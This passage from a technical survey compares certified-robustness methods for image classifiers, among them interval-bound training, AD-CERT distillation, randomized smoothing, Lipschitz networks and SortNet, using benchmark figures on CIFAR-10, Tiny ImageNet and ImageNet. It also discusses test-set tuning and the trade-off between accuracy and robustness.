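| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
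| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT certified more images in all three comparisons, with a lead of 5.4 points at 2/255. But nearly all the settings used for both methods suited AD-CERT. In De Palma's own experiments at 2/255, CC-DIST certified 64.43% of images, which would reduce the lead to less than a point. Its clean accuracy there was 2.4 points higher than AD-CERT's. AD-CERT's developers acknowledge that more tuning or other teachers might help CC-DIST.

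At 2/255, the CC-DIST network was more accurate under attack than the AD-CERT network, and the verifier left about 10% of all test images undecided for CC-DIST, against about 3% for AD-CERT. The CC-DIST network may therefore be just as robust but harder to verify. The evidence for AD-CERT is firmer at 8/255, where its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% over three runs, against 34.68% for CC-DIST and 35.05% for MTL-IBP.

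Further tests of AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 left out the interval term to isolate what a student learns from the teacher. In these tests, the student acquired the teacher's robustness only if it also trained on attacked images. At 8/255, the teacher's adversarial accuracy was 42.48%. A student that copied the teacher's probabilities only on unaltered images reached 0.52%, while one that trained on attacked images reached 41.64%. With the interval term restored, the teacher's robustness mattered surprisingly little. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 only from 35.85% to 35.37%.

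### How much weight the intervals need

The AD-CERT paper also varied the interval weight α on Tiny ImageNet, using eight values from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean and adversarial accuracy rose throughout as the weight fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed. At high weights, the interval term reduces the network's accuracy on images that the verifier could have certified anyway. At very low weights, the network is more accurate but the verifier can no longer finish its proofs. SABR shows the same pattern when the box shrinks.

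The best weight for the interval loss can be very small. AD-CERT used 0.005 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it used 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A weight of 0.01 can still have a strong effect because the interval loss has no upper limit. If the intervals allow a margin of −200, the interval loss is about 200. Multiplied by 0.01, it contributes about 2, ten times the attack's loss in the toy network. The larger weight at 8/255 fits the earlier finding that networks need tighter intervals at large radii.

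### Certified training without certificates

Interval bounds can also help a network resist attacks even if nobody plans to verify it. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained with more PGD steps had a lower interval loss, and asked whether lowering that loss directly would make networks trained with a one-step attack more robust. They tuned the methods only for adversarial accuracy.

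The interval term prevented catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks. MTL-IBP was hard to tune on a deep residual network, because the interval loss there can be very large. If it is a million, MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 adds 10,000 to the loss, whereas Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 multiplies the attack's part by only about 4. De Palma and colleagues also devised ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less computation and also prevented catastrophic overfitting. It sends the pixels' interval widths through the network once, with every weight made positive and the ReLUs left out.

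They trained CNN7 for 160 epochs with each method and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack with noise | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| The same with intervals (Exp-IBP) | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
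| Intervals only (IBP) | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, plain IBP, which never runs an attack, beat ten-step PGD training. Interval bounds alone certified 16.56% of the images, so almost all of the measured robustness was proven. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10%, so none of these networks is much use at that radius. At 8/255, where the networks are more accurate, ten-step PGD training did best and IBP was almost 11 points behind.

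On CIFAR-100, both PGD methods beat every method that used intervals. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which worsens the trade-off between adversarial and certified accuracy. A longer training schedule didn't help there, and neither did replacing Exp-IBP's one-step attack with five steps of PGD.

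## Certificates from random noise and from Lipschitz networks

Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, and complete verifiers run out of time on large networks. Two other kinds of certificate avoid both problems because they don't track the set of perturbed inputs through the layers. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A Lipschitz network's outputs can't change faster than its input, so the margin alone shows how much the input can change without changing the prediction.

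### Pixels as records in a database

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method from privacy research. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation on a database, so that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its defence, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, runs the network many times and averages the scores for each class.

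The privacy guarantee limits how far an attacker can move these averages. It has two parameters, here called a and b. If s_i is the average score of class i, no permitted change can raise it above e^a·s_i + b or lower it below (s_i − b)/e^a. The predicted class k is therefore safe if

$$s_k > e^{2a} \max_{i \neq k} s_i + (1 + e^a)\,b.$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass the test because the right-hand side is 0.68, but scores of 0.75 and 0.25 fail because the right-hand side is 0.81. Lecuyer and colleagues applied PixelDP to Google's Inception network and presented it as the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet.

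### The radius of a majority vote

The PixelDP guarantee is loose, since the classifier is always more robust than the certificate shows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit. They start with any base classifier f and add an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that f gives most often to such noisy copies. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

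$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

To see why the formula holds, suppose there are only two classes. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If f classifies 90% of the original copies correctly, the shift does the most harm when f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to it. That boundary lies 1.28σ = 0.64 from the image. A shift of 0.3 towards it leaves 75% of the copies on the correct side, and a shift of 0.64 leaves exactly half, so the vote is tied.

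The proof uses nothing about f except the two probabilities, so f can have any size and architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f might be the classifier with the flat boundary.

On the toy network at (0, 0), noise with σ = 1 makes the margin negative for about 4.5% of the copies, which gives a certified radius of 1.69. The original network's nearest decision boundary is 1.75 away, at (1.75, 0). (The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary is slightly different.)

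### Counting votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. In the formula, they used a lower confidence limit on that share as p_A and 1 − p_A as p_B. If the limit was no higher than one half, the procedure abstained. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1% per image, whereas a sound verifier never does this. Sampling also caps the radius R at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit on p_A is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies agree.

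Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The ImageNet classifier was ResNet-50, a standard residual network, trained on noisy photographs at full resolution. The table gives results for 500 test images.

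| Euclidean radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Large networks are therefore hard to certify with interval bounds and verifiers, but smoothing avoids this difficulty. Like those methods, it lowers accuracy on clean images. More noise makes larger certified radii possible but also hides more of the picture.

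### From Euclidean distance to single pixels

If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by ε, the change has Euclidean length √3072·ε, or about 55.4ε. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor is 388, and a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.33/255. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which allows larger Euclidean radii and offsets some of this loss.

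*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites several theoretical results showing that smoothing can't give a useful ℓ∞ guarantee once the radius exceeds the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A better proof would therefore not remove this limit. Interval training doesn't have it and does comparatively well at large ℓ∞ radii.

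### Removing the noise first

Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognises noisy images, which usually requires special training. Alternatively, a denoiser can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Diffusion models are suited to this because they generate images by removing noise. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the formula for R still holds.

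*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in combining an existing diffusion model with BEiT-large, a pretrained classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In its experiments, classifying five denoised versions of each noisy copy and taking a vote, instead of classifying just one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

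Denoising also introduces errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. The paper proposes training the classifier adversarially against these misestimates, and reports the best certified accuracies up to that time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for changes measured by Euclidean distance. The certificates still depend on sampling, and every noisy copy must pass through a diffusion model as well as a classifier.

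### Networks with a limit on their rate of change

The Lipschitz bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet in 2013 was far too large to be useful. A Lipschitz network keeps the bound small by design, usually at 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate. If the list of logits has a Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distance, the prediction is safe within a radius of

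$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. With L = 1 and a margin of 1, the radius is 0.71. The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network and has no chance of failure. At (0, 0) in the toy network, the margin's Lipschitz constant of 2 gives a radius of 1.75, exactly the distance to the boundary.

An affine layer has a constant of at most 1 if its matrix doesn't lengthen any vector. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations and reflections, preserve every length, so a chain of them avoids most of the looseness in the AlexNet bound. The simplest way to obtain them is to penalise weights that are far from orthogonal, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that training gets all the way there. Many designs instead let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and use the weights

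$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top),$$

which are orthogonal for every θ. With two inputs, W is a rotation, and training chooses the angle. The network has to recalculate W at every training step, which takes extra computation.

A network with a small Lipschitz constant also needs sufficiently large margins, because tiny margins give certificates that are correct but have radii close to zero. Training therefore adds a penalty for images whose margin is below √2·ε. Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

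### Two billion weights

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made Lipschitz networks much larger by changing the optimiser. Each update moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the network doesn't need to recalculate them from θ. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions, which preserves length exactly. All the radii in the table are Euclidean.

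| Dataset | Weights | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic pictures | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic pictures | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
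| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, the earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison had certified only 14.2% of images. But smoothing had certified 37% in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 57%, so certifying without sampling still greatly reduces accuracy. At 36/255, LipNeXt's lead over earlier work is small, because a network with 86 million weights, trained partly on synthetic images, had already certified 40.7%.

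Extra width helped LipNeXt more than it had helped CNN7 with interval training. Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer network, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

The CIFAR-10 figures are for Euclidean changes, so they can't be ranked with certified accuracies for ℓ∞ changes. A Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255. The larger CIFAR-10 radius, 108/255, corresponds to 1.95/255, so the network with 512 million weights also certifies at least 55.8% of the test images at that ℓ∞ radius. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 would need a Euclidean radius about four times as large as 108/255.

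### SortNet

A network's Lipschitz bound can also use ℓ∞ distance. If no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, the margin can fall by at most 2ε, and a margin above 0.063 is enough for a certificate at 8/255. An ordinary affine layer meets this condition if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this restriction severely limits the radius that networks of ordinary layers can certify on some tasks. Suppose a network has to detect whether at least one of d pixels is white. If a neuron gives each pixel a weight of 1/d, turning a single pixel from black to white changes its output by 1/d. A larger weight on one pixel leaves less for the others. Whatever its depth, such a network can't certify a radius above 1/(2d) on this task, although a radius of 1/2 is possible. With 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006.

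The maximum of the pixel values solves the task. It rises from 0 to 1 when one pixel turns white, but it can't change by more than ε unless some pixel does. The same limit applies to the second-largest value, the third-largest and so on. Each neuron in SortNet therefore adds a learned constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest and calculates a weighted sum. The weights are (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525.

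Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow. SortNet instead drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The average of this maximum equals the weighted sum. In the example, the maximum is 0.8 half of the time, 0.4 a quarter of the time and 0.2 an eighth of the time. In the remaining eighth, all three values are dropped and the result counts as 0.

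For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used six fully connected layers with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer. They also tried a shallower SortNet followed by a small ordinary network, which they certified with interval bounds.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SortNet | 65.96% | 57.03% | 56.67% |
| 2/255 | SortNet with ordinary last layers | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% |
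| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
| 8/255 | SortNet with ordinary last layers | 54.13% | 41.58% | 39.99% |

Certifying the whole test set took about eight seconds. In the 2026 comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, SortNet still leads at 8/255, more than four points ahead of any ReLU network, but at 2/255 it is about eight points behind the best ReLU network.

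A better verifier couldn't close the gap at 2/255. The plain SortNet classifies 57.03% of the images correctly under PGD attack, so a perfect verifier would raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The weakness must lie in what the network has learned. Its clean accuracy of 66% is low for CIFAR-10, possibly because its fully connected layers have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues suggest a convolutional version as future work.

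## What a certificate costs in clean accuracy

With ordinary training, the CNN7 network has a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10. Certified training at 8/255 lowers this to about 54%. Some of that loss comes from making the network robust, because a network trained against PGD attacks also misclassifies more unaltered images. The rest comes from making the robustness provable. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained the same network in all three ways, so their results allow a rough split between the two. MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack's loss with the interval loss, had the best certified accuracy of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

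| Dataset and ε | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Clean, MTL-IBP | Drop from ordinary to PGD | Drop from PGD to MTL-IBP | Certified, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 0.03 | 0.29 | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 2.60 | 9.85 | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 12.56 | 24.43 | 35.41% |
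| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 1.18 | 10.81 | 27.73% |

Certification barely reduces clean accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the drop in clean accuracy from PGD training to MTL-IBP accounts for 79% of the total loss at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 66% at 8/255, so most of the loss comes from making robustness provable.

This split is fair only if the PGD and MTL-IBP networks are about equally robust. At 8/255 they seem to be, with adversarial accuracies of 35.93% and 36.02%. But EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% adversarial accuracy and 78.95% clean accuracy. The certified MTL-IBP network is more than six points below EDAC in adversarial accuracy and almost 25 points below it in clean accuracy.

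The PGD result is also rather weak for this network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used a different optimiser and 30 epochs of PGD training instead of 240, and reached 76.14% clean and 42.55% adversarial accuracy. With that network as the middle step, provability accounts for 59% of the clean accuracy lost at 8/255. The loss from robust training also depends on the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues' larger network lost only about eight points of clean accuracy to PGD training at this radius.

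The same paper has a more direct test of how intervals affect clean accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student network, which copies a robust teacher's probabilities, had a clean accuracy of 77.08% without the interval term and 53.49% with it. This drop of almost 24 points is close to the one in the table. At 2/255, the drop was about nine points.

A better verifier would recover very little of this loss. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies 4,572 of the 10,000 test images before any attack, and an attack fools it on another 1,826. The verifier certifies 3,541 and leaves only 61 undecided. Nearly all the loss therefore occurs during training, when the interval term restricts the weights.

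### A front instead of a point

Most certified training methods have a control that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the interval weight α in MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues tuned their methods for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Their figures may therefore overstate the loss of clean accuracy that certification requires.

Kaulen and colleagues instead look for each method's Pareto front. A trained network is on the front if no other network from the same method is better on clean or certified accuracy without being worse on the other. For example, SABR, which applies intervals to a small box around an attacked image, produced one network with 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy and another with 81.96% and 64.11%. Both are on the front, because each is better on one measure. A network with 80% and 62% would not be, because the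 second network beats it on both.

The search for a front works as follows:

1. Train ten networks with random settings. Record the clean accuracy of each and a quick estimate of its certified accuracy, based on intervals and linear bounds.
2. Fit a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. For settings not yet tried, the model predicts the accuracy and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Train a network with the settings expected to enlarge the area under the front the most, and add the result to the data.
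4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 networks. Run the whole search from three random seeds and merge the fronts.
5. Check the networks on the merged front with α,β-CROWN, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If several have nearly the same accuracies, check only one of them.

The settings include the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of epochs over which ε rises, the radius used in training and the weight of the clean loss. The search rejects extreme trade-offs. At 2/255, for example, a network needs at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

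The quick estimate in step 1 makes the search feasible, but it can rank networks incorrectly. For networks on the fronts, the rank correlation between the estimate and the final certified accuracy averages 0.76. It is only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the search may have discarded good MTL-IBP networks in that setting.

### What better tuning changed

The table shows the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

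| Method | 2/255, highest clean | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest clean | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

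At 2/255, SABR is best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, although MTL-IBP leads by only 0.12 points. The same is true on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR reaches 42.27% clean accuracy and MTL-IBP 30.67% certified accuracy. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy matters more, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy matters more, but the differences are small. At a clean accuracy of about 55%, CROWN-IBP certifies 33.77% of images, MTL-IBP 34.72% and SABR 34.96%.

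Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier papers had underestimated the older methods in particular. CROWN-IBP improved the most. In CTBENCH at 2/255, it had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy, and the new search raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%. The gain came partly from tuning and partly from dropping loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin. Mao and colleagues had used it, but Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it.

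Part of the improvement came from the search restoring the clean loss term. Gowal and colleagues had kept half of the weight on this term at the end of training, but later work largely dropped it. The CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy kept more than half of the weight on it.

Better tuning also reduced the clean accuracy lost to certified training at 2/255. The SABR network with 64.11% certified accuracy has a clean accuracy 6.7 points below that of the PGD-trained network, compared with almost ten points for MTL-IBP in CTBENCH. Its certified accuracy is only 0.3 points lower than that of MTL-IBP. There was no such gain at 8/255, where the MTL-IBP network closest to the CTBENCH result has 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, both slightly below the CTBENCH figures.

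The last few certified images require the largest loss of clean accuracy per image. On SABR's trade-off front at 2/255, giving up 1.1 points of clean accuracy raises certified accuracy from 60.03% to 64.11%, but giving up another 2.1 points adds only 0.4 points. Methods tuned for certified accuracy alone end up at this end of the front.

### The price in computing time

Verification took much longer than training for the newer methods. At 2/255, checking the front with α,β-CROWN took 226 hours for IBP, 752 for CROWN-IBP, 1,315 for MTL-IBP and 1,590 for SABR, a total of about 162 days on one high-end graphics card. The searches, which trained 300 networks each, took between 96 and 318 hours. At 8/255, where fast bounds settle most images, verification took between 202 and 518 hours per method.

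A few hard images took up most of this time. With a limit of 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, verification at 2/255 fell to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR, and the fronts contained mostly the same networks. The paper describes this as a more than tenfold reduction, but its own figures give a factor of six or seven. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of certifying a few more images with ever longer time limits.

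### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in certified training commonly choose their settings by looking at accuracy on the test images, even though a test set is supposed to show how well a network does on images that played no part in building it. Kaulen and colleagues called this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it in their main experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

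Choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a point. If 300 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.4 points better than it really was. The actual bias is probably smaller because the networks are all tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones, so their errors aren't independent.

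To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings, and used the test images only at the end. At 2/255, every front from the new searches was worse than the one tuned on the test set. At 8/255, this was true almost everywhere. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. But some of the gap may arise because setting aside a fifth of the images can leave fewer to train on.

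Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their fronts with three random seeds each. On average, some networks were then worse than others in both clean and certified accuracy, so the results no longer formed a front. The largest standard deviation was about half a percentage point, and Kaulen and colleagues ignore differences from earlier work that are smaller than this. Many published improvements in certified training are no larger than that standard deviation.

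These problems also affect the claim that AD-CERT leads on Tiny ImageNet. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a certified accuracy of 28.19% for AD-CERT and calls it the highest among the methods compared. It uses the CTBENCH figure of 27.73% for MTL-IBP and omits the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues obtained. The clean accuracies are almost equal, at 40.06% for AD-CERT and 39.75% for MTL-IBP.

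This doesn't show that MTL-IBP is the better method, because it was tuned more than AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 MTL-IBP networks, varying the training radius, the attack radius and the optimiser. AD-CERT's developers did little tuning because verification took so much computation, and they limited the branch-and-bound stage to 400 seconds per image. The same search might improve AD-CERT too. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's 65.08% is still higher than any result on the new fronts, but only by about half a point.

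### Progress since 2018

Certified accuracy has improved much more at the small radius than at the large one. The table shows results over time for ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 with interval bounds.

| Year and method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, IBP (Gowal and colleagues) | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| 2021, IBP with CNN7 (Shi and colleagues) | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
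| 2022, SABR (Müller and colleagues) | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| 2024, MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| 2026, AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by 15 points and clean accuracy by nine. (The gain is 11 points when measured from the best single network of 2018, which Wong and colleagues trained with their linear bound.) Two thirds of the improvement came with SABR. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than four points, mostly because of the better network design and initialisation of 2021. New training losses have added less than one point in the five years since. The best result from the searches by Kaulen and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated August 2026, is 35.74%, which still leaves that gain below one point.

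Measurements by Mao and colleagues may explain why the two radii differ. They compared certified accuracy with propagation tightness, which is close to 1 when the intervals fit the network's real outputs. At small radii, networks with looser intervals consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to 0. At large radii, looser intervals didn't reliably help. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

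Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 rose by about 31 points over roughly the same period, largely through bigger networks and millions of synthetic training images. Most papers on certified training still use CNN7 and the original 50,000 images so that their results are comparable. Some of the standstill in certified accuracy may therefore come from this shared setup, although widening interval-trained networks has so far helped only a little.

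### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

Better methods can't remove a trade-off that comes from the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

Each example has a label y of 1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. It also has many weak features, for example 10,000, each following a normal distribution with mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

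An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. The classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the two advantages. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so in 95% of attacked examples they disagree with the strong feature, which is correct. Without an attack, the two kinds of feature disagree in only 5% of examples, and there the weak features are correct. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 1% of all examples. It can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the cases where the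 two disagree. Under attack, that fifth is all it gets right, and its accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. In general, if the strong feature is correct with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works, so neither a larger network nor a better verifier would help. It does not establish whether photographs resemble this distribution.

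### Are real images separated?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image datasets don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They found that in CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images of different classes have a largest pixel difference of about 0.21. Balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) could overlap only if their centres were within 0.063 of each other, so balls around images of different classes in that set don't overlap.

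When classes are separated like this, giving each input the class of the nearest training image produces an accurate and robust classifier. Any image in the ball around a training picture of a cat is at most 0.031 from that picture and at least 0.18 from every image of another class, so the classifier labels the whole ball "cat". Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't inherent in these data. They attribute it to training methods that don't keep the network smooth enough around the images, or that generalise poorly to new ones.

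Their argument has a gap because it relies on a finite sample. Two images count as well separated if they differ substantially in just one of 3,072 values, and even pictures of the same class usually do. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though they proved that it forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In a sample of 50,000 examples, the closest two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker's limit is 0.06. Separation in a sample shows that a classifier can be robust on that sample, but not that any classifier is accurate and robust on new images.

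Human vision is better evidence that the data do not impose a severe limit. In the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people still recognised about nine in ten of the images attacked at 8/255.

### A limit in the data or in the proof method

A conflict in the data would apply to every classifier, so it can't explain why two equally robust networks differ in clean accuracy. At 8/255, the PGD and MTL-IBP networks in CTBENCH both have an adversarial accuracy of about 36%, but their clean accuracies are 78.71% and 54.28%. If the PGD network is as robust as it seems, the data allow far better clean accuracy than certified training achieves. This remains uncertain without a proof of the PGD network's robustness, because a stronger attack might still lower its 36%.

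SortNet, which limits how fast its outputs can change, gives firmer evidence because its robustness is proven. At 8/255, it certifies five more images in every hundred than MTL-IBP, at about the same clean accuracy, so the data can't be what keeps the certified accuracy of ReLU networks near 36%.

A proof method can also make the trade-off worse. Mao and colleagues compared their results with a recent form of randomized smoothing, whose certificates are better suited to Euclidean changes than to ℓ∞ ones. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98%, with a clean accuracy of 65.47%. At 8/255, its best certified accuracy was 14.57%, with a clean accuracy of 39.86%.

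Intervals don't impose a fixed limit either, according to the theorem of Baader and colleagues. In practice, the limit is what gradient descent can find in a network of manageable size.

Some images may be hard for every method. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks could be proved robust on each test image. None of the six could be proved robust on 452 of the 10,000 images. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images. These digits may be so ambiguous that a change of 0.3 makes them look like another digit, in which case the limit is in the data. But all six networks were trained with intervals, so they may share a weakness of that method. Checking whether SortNet fails on the same digits would help distinguish the two explanations.
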